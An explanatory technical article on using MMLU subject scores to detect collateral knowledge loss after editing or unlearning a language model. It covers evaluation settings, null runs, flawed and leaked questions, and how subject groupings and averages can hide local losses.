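# Using MMLU subject scores to check a language model for collateral damage after editing or unlearning

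## Model editing, unlearning and the MMLU test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. It was published in 2020 to compare language models. People now also use it to check whether a finished model has lost anything else after they alter it to correct a fact or remove a dangerous topic. They usually give the test to the model before the change (the baseline model) and after it (the modified model), then compare the scores. A drop suggests collateral damage, meaning an unintended loss of knowledge or ability.

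The overall average shows only whether the model got worse on the whole. Because the questions are sorted by subject, the subject scores can also show where the loss occurred, for example in virology but not in law. How much they reveal depends on what the change did inside the model and on how many questions each score is based on.

### What the two kinds of change do

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives new answers about chosen facts without full retraining. The best-known family of methods is called locate-then-edit. Meng and colleagues introduced its first prominent member, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They traced where a model holds a fact and found that feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers play a large part, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) recounts. ROME treats one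 weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a memory. The input that represents the subject of a sentence is a key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method searches for a value $v$ that leads the model to answer "Rome", then adds a correction $\Delta$ to the matrix so that $(W + \Delta)k \approx v$. ROME's successor, MEMIT, writes many facts in a batch instead of one at a time. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a later method of the same name, which restricts the correction so that it spares a sample of other stored facts.

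Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, often a whole topic. It usually requires two collections of text: a forget set covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set covering the knowledge to keep. Training then minimises the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), a method for removing hazardous knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. CUT gives the baseline model two short prompts about a keyword from the topic, one casting it as a novice and the other as an expert. It subtracts the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) on the expert prompt from those on the novice prompt, which gives a direction from expertise towards ignorance. The forget loss is the squared distance between the modified model's activations on a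 forget text and the baseline model's activations on the same text, shifted along that direction. The retain loss is the same distance measured on a retain text without the shift, and a multiplier sets its weight. CUT's successor, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), keeps this retain loss but drops the novice and expert prompts. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU's forget loss as pulling the activations on every forget text towards one fixed random vector, multiplied by a constant. The model's next-word predictions then become less confident when the topic comes up, and its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

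### Why other knowledge can suffer

The same weights are used for many facts, so neither editing nor unlearning is guaranteed to affect only its target. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the view behind ROME, in which a single matrix maps a set of keys to their values. An edit that adds $\Delta$ to that matrix therefore shifts the output for any other key $k'$ by $\Delta k'$. ROME's update is "rank one", meaning that $\Delta$ is the product of a column $a$ and a row $b^\top$, so the shift equals $a\,(b^\top k')$. The shift is always along $a$, and its size depends on how much $k'$ overlaps with $b$, so only keys orthogonal to $b$ are unaffected. Most shifts may be too small to change an answer, but the form of the update doesn't rule out larger ones.

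AlphaEdit addresses this term. It gathers the keys of facts worth preserving into a matrix $K_0$ and projects the correction so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer returns the same values for those keys as before. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), preservation in ROME and MEMIT is only an empirical by-product of the optimisation. AlphaEdit's guarantee is limited because the method computes the projection once, from a fixed sample of knowledge. A fact outside the sample is protected only to the extent that its key resembles the keys in the sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) calls the projection approximate for this reason and cites work showing that the leakage accumulates over successive edits.

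The damage also occurs in practice. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited medical facts into several models and then asked off-topic questions that the baseline model had answered correctly. On one of their two question sets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 61.6% of these right after edits with ROME and 86.7% after edits with AlphaEdit. Some of the drop may be noise, because a score that starts at 100% can only fall, but noise can hardly explain the 25-point gap between the two methods on the same model and questions.

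In unlearning, the risk of collateral damage comes from the choice of texts. The retain loss keeps the model steady on whatever the retain set contains but does not directly protect anything else. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts from biology and computing, but CUT worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, so they used Wikitext, a general corpus, instead. That leaves ordinary virology close to the forget texts, with no retain texts of its own. They warn that with the wrong forget distribution, "we will either delete too little or too much information." Their subject scores, which a later section discusses, showed losses in subjects close to the target.

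Collateral damage grows when a model is edited or unlearned repeatedly. *FedAlphaEdit* describes it as a recurring finding that unrelated knowledge gradually decays under successive edits, and Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, list the loss of general ability among the main problems of repeated unlearning. A check after the first edit therefore gives little assurance that the model will still be intact after many more.

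### What MMLU contains

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test what models learn from large amounts of text. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some fields are split into separate subjects by level, such as high school psychology and professional psychology. Every question has four choices and one correct answer, so blind guessing scores 25% on average.

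An item from elementary mathematics, slightly reworded, looks like this:

> Thirty people want to play basketball in teams of five. How do you find the number of teams?
> (A) 30 + 5 = 35
> (B) 30 ÷ 5 = 6
> (C) 30 × 5 = 150
> (D) 30 − 5 = 25

The answer is B. A question from the philosophy subject asks what the right action maximises in G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism" (the good, as opposed to pleasure, happiness or virtue). The first question requires reasoning, while the philosophy question tests recall of a doctrine. MMLU mixes the two kinds throughout, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost a stored fact.

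When the test appeared, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the smaller versions scored near chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. Leading models had reached about 88% by mid-2024, and MMLU has lost much of its value for ranking the best of them. This hardly matters for a damage check, because the baseline model only has to answer enough questions correctly for a loss to be measurable. Much of the research also uses small open models with middling scores. Zephyr-7B, one of the two models on which Li and colleagues tried CUT, started at 58.5%. Low baseline scores are the bigger problem, because a subject score cannot show a loss if the model was already guessing, as GPT-3 more or less was on college chemistry at 26%.

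There are two common ways to score an answer. In the original procedure, the prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, and gives the question followed by "Answer:". The tester then takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without the model writing any text. Li and colleagues scored their models in much the same way but without solved examples. The other method is to let the model write a response and extract the letter from it. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, gives an example prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a last line containing only the answer letter in a fixed format. The choice of method can affect a before-and-after comparison, because a modified model that has become less fluent might still rank the right letter first but fail to produce a usable last line.

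### Groups and question counts

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the subjects into four groups: STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), the humanities, the social sciences, and "other", which includes medicine, business and subjects that don't fit elsewhere. The table sums EvalScope's counts for each subject, using a subject list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

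| Group | Subjects | Test questions | Two largest subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 18 | 3,018 | elementary mathematics (378), high school biology (310) |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | professional law (1,534), moral scenarios (895) |
| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | professional psychology (612), high school psychology (545) |
| Other | 14 | 3,242 | miscellaneous (783), nutrition (306) |
| All | 57 | 14,042 | |

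One subject, anatomy, is grouped differently in different sources. The Hugging Face list puts its 135 questions under "other", while the tables in the original paper and in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, put them under STEM. With anatomy included, STEM has 3,153 questions, and "other" has 3,107 without it. The difference is small, but anyone comparing group scores from two papers should check where each put anatomy, particularly if the change under study concerns medicine.

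Sources also differ on how many questions MMLU contains. Hendrycks and colleagues report 15,908, but the parts they list add up to 15,904: five per subject as solved examples, 1,540 for validation and 14,079 for testing. The released test set has 14,042 questions, 37 fewer than the paper reports, and *The WoW* (2026), a paper on a training corpus, also counts 14,042 when it sorts MMLU by discipline. The older figure still appears in later work, such as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), so a paper that gives 14,079 may have used the same test. Some questions also appear more than once, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page counts 13,937 distinct items after merging those with identical text.

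The subjects vary widely in size. Ten have exactly 100 questions, the minimum for a subject, while professional law makes up 11% of the test. That subject and moral scenarios together account for just over half of the humanities questions. An average over all questions therefore depends heavily on a few subjects. Scores in computer security or medical genetics barely affect it, though these subjects may be much closer to the target of an unlearning run.

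### How MMLU became the standard check

MMLU suits this purpose because it is broad, a program can mark it, and most models already have a published score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says on its *MMLU* page that the test is often used as a headline indicator of general knowledge and that scores by discipline can reveal strengths and weaknesses. In unlearning, Li and colleagues define success as lower accuracy on their own questions about hazardous topics together with steady results on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They also report separate scores for the MMLU subjects closest to those topics. In editing, Chen and colleagues run MMLU after a series of medical edits to look for damage in other fields, alongside tests of commonsense, factual recall, truthfulness and arithmetic.

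Many papers report only the pooled MMLU figure. Pan and Wang, whose ICCU method blocks forbidden topics with written refusal rules and without changing the weights, use MMLU to check that ordinary questions still get through. They report the share of MMLU questions the system refuses instead of its accuracy. That share is 3.3% with Qwen3-14B and 3.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 28.4% and 14.5% for a simpler filter. This is a persuasive comparison of the two filters but much weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost. On the full test, 3.3% is about 463 questions, so a system could refuse all 410 questions in virology, college biology and medical genetics and still have the same overall refusal rate.

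## Preparing the test: identical settings and sound questions

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of an edit only if nothing else differs between the two runs. The tester has to keep the same version of the evaluation software, the same prompt wording, the same solved examples in the same order, and the same chat template, scoring method, order of options, numerical precision and batch size. Some of these barely matter, but others can move the score of an untouched model by ten points or more, which is enough to hide a real loss or create the appearance of one.

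### Software and scoring

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run MMLU. The original code uses letter scoring, described earlier, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, checks which token (a word or part of one) the model would write next, so the model gets no credit if it would write some other word. The January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. Contributors have since brought the Harness into line with the original code, so scores from an old and a new copy of the Harness can differ by about 15 points.

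The scoring method also affects how large a loss appears. LLaMA-65B beat LLaMA-7B by 28.5 points under the original code but by only 14.6 under the old Harness. Damage that reduced the larger model to the smaller one's level would have looked about half as bad under the Harness. Two-point losses reported in two different papers may therefore reflect quite different amounts of damage.

Published scores make a poor baseline because they may come from different test settings. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, ran 25 models with standard prompts and got scores up to 5.0 points away from those the developers had reported. Yi 34B came within 0.1 points, but Mistral 7B scored 56.6% against a reported 60.1%. Anyone who edited Mistral 7B, tested it with HELM and used the developer's figure as the "before" score would have found a 3.5-point loss even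 if the edit had not affected the score.

Developers' own test programs can be unusual, too. The one in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) takes the model's most probable next token and, if that isn't a valid answer letter, uses the most probable of the four letters instead. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but in a damage check it would hide that a modified model had stopped answering with letters.

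Letter scoring can give badly wrong results with a chat template, the markers and fixed text that wrap each message to a model trained for conversation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers with no solved examples, 75.2% when it wrote them after five examples, and 75.8% with letter scoring on a plain prompt. Letter scoring with the chat template gave 21.1%, because the letter did not reliably appear at the position the program was reading. A score that low is obviously wrong, but the same comparison gave gaps of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, which few people would spot from the score alone. A tester can catch most such mismatches by printing a few dozen prompts and checking that the four letters together get most of the probability.

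Written answers avoid that problem but add two settings, the maximum answer length and the rule for extracting the answer. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Verma got 51.6% from Qwen3-8B with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off 59% of the answers. Three extraction rules applied to the same text gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. These effects are probably milder on multiple-choice questions with short answers, but they matter if the edit changes how the model writes. If the edit makes the model wordier, more of its answers will be cut off, and the lower score will look like lost knowledge. The share of cut-off and unreadable answers therefore belongs next to the score for both the original and the modified model.

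### Prompts, examples and the hidden date

Even the order of the solved examples can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This was only one model and five orders, so a 34-point spread may be unusual. But *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a similarly large swing on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, when the examples were presented differently. With one prompt wording, Llama-3.2-3B got 88.2% right without examples, 36.6% with two examples placed inline and 89.5% with the same two presented as earlier turns of a chat. Falcon3-3B's score hardly changed. Chat formatting doesn't always help, since applying the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026).

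No setup suits every model, so the tester should pick one that gives the baseline model a believable score and then keep it unchanged. A second, quite different setup is also worth running, because a loss that appears in both is unlikely to come from the format. For example, one setup could use letter scoring with five examples and the other written answers with none.

Some chat templates, including those of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, insert the current date above the user's instructions. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied only that date, over the whole of 2024, and found that MMLU scores differed by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the best and worst days, depending on the model. No date was consistently better. Someone who tests the baseline in March and the modified model in April can therefore pick up a difference caused by the date without noticing. Deleting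 the date from the template or using the same date in both tests prevents this.

### Rounding, batch size and the order of options

Batch size and hardware can change a model's answers because computers round numbers. As *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains, adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the routines on a graphics processor (GPU) can split their sums differently for different batch sizes. If two answer letters are nearly tied, this rounding can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of GPUs also change a model's output, even when the model always takes its most probable token, and attributes this to the limited precision of the common BF16 number format. Some serving software now offers "batch-invariant" routines,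 which remove the dependence on batch size.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much several such settings affect the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B. They report the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of the mean. The last column gives it in percentage points, based on the model's accuracy of about 67%.

| Setting varied | Values tried | Relative variation | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
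| Date in the template | every day of 2024 | 0.78% | 0.5 |
| Wording of the system instruction | 6 versions | 0.78% | 0.5 |
| Order of options | 5 random orders | 0.75% | 0.5 |
| Batch size | 1 to 128 | 0.61% | 0.4 |
| Numerical precision | BF16, FP16, FP32 | 0.52% | 0.3 |
| GPU model | 3 models | 0.48% | 0.3 |

The variation may be even smaller on the full test. Most of the MMLU gaps in *Dating the Model* are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of five questions per subject. In a sample of that size, one changed answer moves the score by 0.35 points. Over all 14,042 questions, changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out, though they cancel much less within a single subject of 100 questions.

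Numerical precision needs extra care because people often save and reload a modified model in a different format from the baseline. In Verma's comparison, Qwen3-14B scored 76.9% on MMLU and a version compressed to 4-bit weights scored 76.2%. A compressed Mistral-7B scored 4.9 points higher than the original, which Verma attributes to noise. Either difference could be mistaken for the effect of an edit.

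Changing the order of the options can shift scores in single subjects by far more than the half point in the table. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the options in college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts, and eleven models' scores on the three subjects together changed by between −8.3 and +6.0 points. They had to rewrite some questions first, because an option such as "both A and B" stops making sense when the others move.

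Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, counted only questions that a model got right with both the original and a shuffled answer order. On this stricter count, Yi-34B fell from 75.8% to 67.7% and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 59.3% to 46.5%, with the largest falls in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. These falls differ from ordinary drops in accuracy because the model has to be right twice, but they show how many correct answers depend on the position of the right option. An edit could change those answers without removing any knowledge.

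### The null run

Nobody can control every setting, so a careful tester also does a null run, which repeats the test on a model that hasn't been meaningfully changed to measure how much scores vary anyway. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares this to weighing the same object twice before trusting the scale. Kaplan was looking for changes in a model's safe behaviour, not its knowledge, but the same design works for both. He first compared two samples of answers from the same model and found no difference. He then fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and, as a control, on correct medical advice. The harmful advice caused a far greater shift. Without the control, he could not have separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

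For MMLU, four kinds of repeat are useful, and each answers a different question.

| Repeat | What a difference from the first run reveals |
|---|---|
| Baseline, identical settings | Something uncontrolled, such as batching, hardware or a hidden date |
| Baseline, saved and reloaded exactly like the modified model | The effect of file conversion or lower precision |
| Baseline, with another batch size or order of options | How many answers are near ties, and in which subjects |
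| A model given a harmless update of similar size | The cost of disturbing the weights at all, whatever the target |

Two runs of the same model with identical settings can produce exactly the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got identical outputs whenever they held the date fixed. If the score still changes, the tester should find the cause before continuing.

For editing, the tester could make the harmless update by writing the same number of facts about invented people or towns, using the same method and layer. Re-entering facts the model already gets right would not work, because the method would have little to correct and would barely change the weights. For unlearning, removing an invented topic is a better control than training on the retain texts alone, because in CUT and RMU an unchanged model already has a retain loss of zero, so that training would leave the weights unchanged.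 Adding a random change of the same overall size to the same weight matrices is easier, but a random direction may overlap less with the inputs the model actually uses and so make the real update look worse than it is.

Suppose the harmless update lowers the score by 0.8 points and the real one lowers it by 1.0. Most of the loss then probably comes from updating the model at all, and little of it from the topic removed. The loss is still collateral damage. The control only helps to explain it, and may be a reason to try a gentler update.

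A null run that shows little variation can give false confidence in small score differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions drawn. Repeats on the same questions show only prediction noise. In one of the paper's examples, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model repeated its own answers exactly on every run, the two-question gap would mean little, because a fresh set of questions could easily reverse it. Estimating data noise requires a standard error, which a later section works out.

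It is worth repeating the test on the modified model too, since its answers may be less stable than the baseline's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's confidence averaged 42% on answers that changed with the date and 84% on those that didn't. RMU lowers confidence on the target topic, so more of the modified model's answers on that topic may depend on trivial settings.

### Flawed questions

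Some MMLU questions contain errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-check 100 randomly chosen questions from every subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked, in order, whether the question was clear, the options were clear, exactly one option was correct, and that option matched the official key. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, gives an estimated error rate of 6.49% for the whole test when subjects are weighted by size.

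The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. The table first lists subjects related to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which Li and colleagues targeted for unlearning, then the next three worst subjects overall.

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Flawed, per 100 checked | Of these, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 |
| High school biology | 310 | 5 | 2 |
| College biology | 144 | 2 | 1 |
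| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer security | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| College computer science | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 2 |

Virology, the MMLU subject closest to a biosecurity target, also has the least reliable questions. Many of the wrong answer keys are for easy questions, such as the definition of a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect errors in parsing the source, mostly the textbook *Human Virology*. Good models therefore lose marks for correct answers. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on the sound ones.

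A wrong key does more than lower the score. It also shrinks any loss. Suppose a model knows the true answer to a share $a$ of the questions and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. On a sound question its chance of a mark is $a$. On a question with a wrong key it gets the mark only if it misses the truth and happens to land on the keyed option, which has a chance of $(1-a)/3$. If a share $s$ of the questions is sound and a share $w$ has a wrong key, the expected score is

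$$s\,a + w\,\frac{1-a}{3},$$

plus whatever the remaining questions contribute. When $a$ falls by one point, the score falls by $s - w/3$ points.

For virology, $w$ is 0.33. Another 24 questions in each hundred are flawed because they are unclear or have no single right answer. If scores on these questions depend on knowledge as much as scores on sound questions do, $s$ is 0.67 and the subject score falls by 0.56 points for every point of knowledge lost. If they don't depend on knowledge at all, $s$ is 0.43 and the subject score falls by 0.32 points. A true loss of ten points in virology would therefore look like a loss of three to six. In computer security, where three keys in a hundred are wrong, the same loss would show up almost in full. Someone comparing the two subject scores could wrongly conclude that the biosecurity unlearning had been the more precise of the two.

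Memorised answer keys can have the opposite effect. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on flawed questions than on sound ones, which they think may be a sign of memorisation. If the baseline model has memorised a wrong answer key and the update erases it, the score drops even though the model has lost no useful knowledge.

### Questions the model has already seen

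Many models have probably been trained on some of MMLU's public questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for nine questions from each subject, 513 in total. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results together with the right answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 18.1% of those in STEM. Philosophy had the highest rate at 66.7%, followed by anatomy at 55.6%, while computer security and medical genetics each had 33.3%.

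The subject figures are too rough to act on. Philosophy's 66.7% is six questions out of nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. A web search also finds what is online, and a particular model may not have trained on it.

In their second experiment, Reddy and Karmakar gave six models 100 questions, then the same questions with key names replaced by indirect descriptions. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points in their breakdown by model and by 11.5 in their breakdown by subject, a discrepancy they don't explain. Accuracy fell by almost 20 points in both professional law and moral scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and some may be harder than the originals, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

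In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created leaks. For each model, they took 600 unfamiliar questions that it had got wrong, trained it on half of them, and checked which detection methods could tell the halves apart. The method they chose has the model write out the answer options and compares these with the originals. On MMLU it reached 82 to 88 on the F1 score, which combines missed leaks and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. This is useful but not excellent, since flagging every question would score 67. Across all of MMLU, the method flagged 35% of questions for DeepSeek and very few for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A list of leaked questions made for one model may not fit another, so leakage has to be checked on the baseline model itself.

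The baseline and the modified model have seen the same leaked questions, but the leakage cancels out only if the update affects memorised wording and real knowledge equally. An update may disrupt the memorised wording of a question and leave the fact intact. The model then fails the MMLU question but can still answer a rephrased version, so the drop in score overstates the loss of knowledge. The model may also keep a memorised question and answer after losing the knowledge around it, in which case the drop understates the loss. This second case is more likely if the retain set contains MMLU questions or pages that quote them.

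Two quick checks help to separate these cases. One is to compare the loss on flagged and unflagged questions. The other is to reword a sample of the questions that the model got right before the update and wrong after it, and ask them again. Questions that the model got right both times can also be reworded, to see whether any of those answers rest on memory alone.

### Correcting, excluding or reporting both

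In virology, the the way a tester handles flawed questions makes a large difference. Keeping all 166 questions with the original key makes the result comparable with published figures but understates any loss. Dropping every flawed question leaves 43 of the 100 that the experts checked, so few that chance will strongly affect the score. Correcting the 33 wrong keys raises the number to 76. MMLU-Redux includes suggested answers for this purpose, though someone who knows virology should check them. When three reviewers judged the same virology questions, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

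It is safest to report the original and corrected scores side by side. If the model's score on the 33 questions with wrong keys rises after modification, when graded with those original keys, the model is probably now picking answers at random where it used to pick the correct ones.

Correcting the answer key can't fix a leaked question, so the tester has to either drop leaked questions or report their scores separately. Separate scores are usually better, because the flags are unreliable and readers can then see whether the flagged questions affect the result. Either way, the tester should choose the list of questions before running the modified model and use the same list for both models. More than half of the virology sample is in doubt, so choosing the questions afterwards could determine the result.

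## Dividing the questions into groups

The tester has to decide how to combine each model's 14,042 answers into scores. A single average works well for detecting damage spread evenly over the subjects, but poorly for damage in only one or two of them, which is the likely result of a change aimed at one topic.

### How an average hides a local loss

Suppose subject $s$ has $n_s$ of the test's $N$ questions, and accuracy on it goes from $a_s$ before the change to $a'_s$ after it. In the question-weighted average every question counts equally, so the average before the change is $\sum_s n_s a_s / N$. Subtracting the average after the change gives

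$$\text{fall in the average} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,(a_s - a'_s).$$

Each subject lowers the overall average by its own loss multiplied by its share of the questions. If accuracy in computer security, which has 100 of the 14,042 questions (0.71%), fell from 75% to 45% and no other subject changed, the average would fall by only 0.21 points. An average that weights all 57 subjects equally would fall by 0.53 points. This makes the loss more visible, but few readers would suspect from either figure that the model had lost 40% of its correct answers in one subject.

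The table applies the same 30-point loss to four subjects in turn.

| Subject that loses 30 points | Questions | Fall in question-weighted average | Fall in subject-weighted average | Fall in its official group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 100 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.95 (STEM) |
| Virology | 166 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.60 ("other") |
| High school biology | 310 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 2.95 (STEM) |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9.78 (humanities) |

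A subject with about 246 questions, the mean size, has the same weight in both averages. Sixteen subjects are larger than that and hold 56% of the test's questions. The other 41, including virology, medical genetics and all the computing subjects, gain influence when subjects count equally. However, one answer in a 100-question subject then counts fifteen times as much as one in professional law, so luck on a few questions has more effect. If a paper gives both averages, a larger fall in the subject-weighted one means that scores fell more in the smaller subjects than in the larger ones.

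Most published averages are probably question-weighted, because common software computes them that way. Hugging Face's *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, a page with a copy of the LM Evaluation Harness's settings, shows that the Harness weights by size both within each group and overall. Hendrycks and colleagues also used weighted averages. They report 43.9% for the largest GPT-3, whereas a plain mean of its four group scores would be 44.2%. The choice of weighting alone causes this 0.3-point difference, which is larger than the effect of the 30-point loss in computer security on the overall average. Anyone who computes the before and after averages with different programs should therefore recompute both from the subject scores.

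Some averages omit most MMLU subjects. Mai and Liang explain that the MMLU score on HELM Lite, a shorter version of Stanford's evaluation, covers only abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. A 30-point loss in computer security would lower the mean of those five by about 6 points, but a loss in virology would not affect it. Their separate HELM MMLU leaderboard covers all 57 subjects and includes the individual predictions, so anyone can regroup the results.

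### Losses and gains that cancel

An average can also stay the same because some subjects rise while others fall. Thirty new correct answers elsewhere would offset the 30 lost in computer security, and that is a gain of only 2.0 points in professional law or 3.4 points in moral scenarios. The model can make such gains without learning anything. Nearly all of the 895 moral scenarios questions have the same form, in which the model reads two short stories and picks one of four fixed combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". A change that makes the model slightly more inclined towards one of these combinations can alter dozens of answers at once.

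Conversely, a fall in one subject can look like mild damage to the whole group. A 10-point fall in moral scenarios, which may come from a quirk of its question format, lowers the humanities score by 1.9 points even if scores in history, law and philosophy don't change.

A simple remedy is to report the total weighted loss of the subjects whose scores fell separately from the total weighted gain of those whose scores rose. The gain minus the loss is the change in the average. Both totals will be above zero even for a harmless change, because scores in small subjects vary by chance, so the same two totals from a null run should appear beside them.

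People may trust averages too much because averages work well for comparing ordinary models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared subject scores across 4,272 models and found a median correlation of 0.92 between pairs of subjects. About 98% of these models were community-made variants of a fairly small number of originals, so the correlations mostly reflect general strength. Unlearning is meant to break this pattern by lowering the score in one subject without changing the scores in related ones.

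### The four official groups

Splitting the average into STEM, humanities, social sciences and "other" helps less than one might expect, as the last column of the table shows. A 30-point loss in computer security lowers the STEM score by less than one point. Questions are also spread unevenly across the subjects within the groups. In the humanities, professional law and moral scenarios make up more than half of the 4,705 questions, leaving 2,276 for the other eleven subjects, from jurisprudence to world religions. The two psychology subjects make up 38% of the social sciences questions. A quarter of the questions in "other" come from the miscellaneous subject, which mixes agriculture, rough numerical estimates and pop culture. Xie and colleagues left that subject out of their analysis because its questions had too little in common.

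A more serious problem for anyone checking an unlearning run in biology is that the official groups separate related subjects. Seven health subjects are in "other": clinical knowledge, college medicine, human aging, medical genetics, nutrition, professional medicine and virology. They have 1,505 questions, just under half the group, which also includes marketing, management and accounting. Anatomy and the two biology subjects are in STEM with mathematics and physics, while human sexuality, which covers pregnancy and sexual differentiation, is in the social sciences. If all seven health subjects lost 10 points, "other" would fall by 4.8 and the overall average by 1.1. A reader would see the drop in the group score but could not tell whether it came from the health subjects or from others such as marketing.

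Medical tools therefore use their own selections of subjects. Medplexity, a toolkit for medical evaluation, uses clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine, for a total of 1,089 questions. This set is sensible for testing a medical assistant but would be poor for checking a biosecurity unlearning run, since it omits virology. Factly, a small program for running MMLU, sorts the subjects into seven groups, with separate ones for medicine, computer science, and business and law.

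Papers don't always follow the official division even when they use its group names. A table in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts professional law in the social sciences, philosophy in "other", and virology in STEM. It lists US foreign policy in two groups. It also includes "high school economics" and "human rights", which are not MMLU subjects, and omits moral scenarios, high school world history and high school computer science. Its humanities group has 1,412 questions, including 354 on human aging and human sexuality, while the official group has 4,705. The scores may still use the official groups, but a reader can't tell, so it would be unwise to compare the paper's humanities score with those from other papers.

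Anatomy is a smaller case of the same problem. The LM Evaluation Harness counts it as STEM, but the subject list from Hugging Face puts it under "other". A tester who runs the Harness and then groups the results with the Hugging Face list will get different scores for those two groups than the Harness reports. A few lines in an appendix, listing the subjects in each group and their question counts, would show readers which grouping the tester used.

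### Target, near and far subjects

MMLU's official groups follow academic disciplines, but a damage check needs to group subjects by how closely they relate to the change. Target subjects are those the change aims at, near subjects are closely related to the target, and far subjects are unrelated to it. A loss in a target subject is intended. A loss in a near subject suggests that the change was too broad, and a loss in a far subject suggests that it harmed the model generally.

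In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested whether damage follows such layers. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clearly separate topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on other topics. With two models and three unlearning methods, the average damage was always greatest on the forget set and smallest on other topics.

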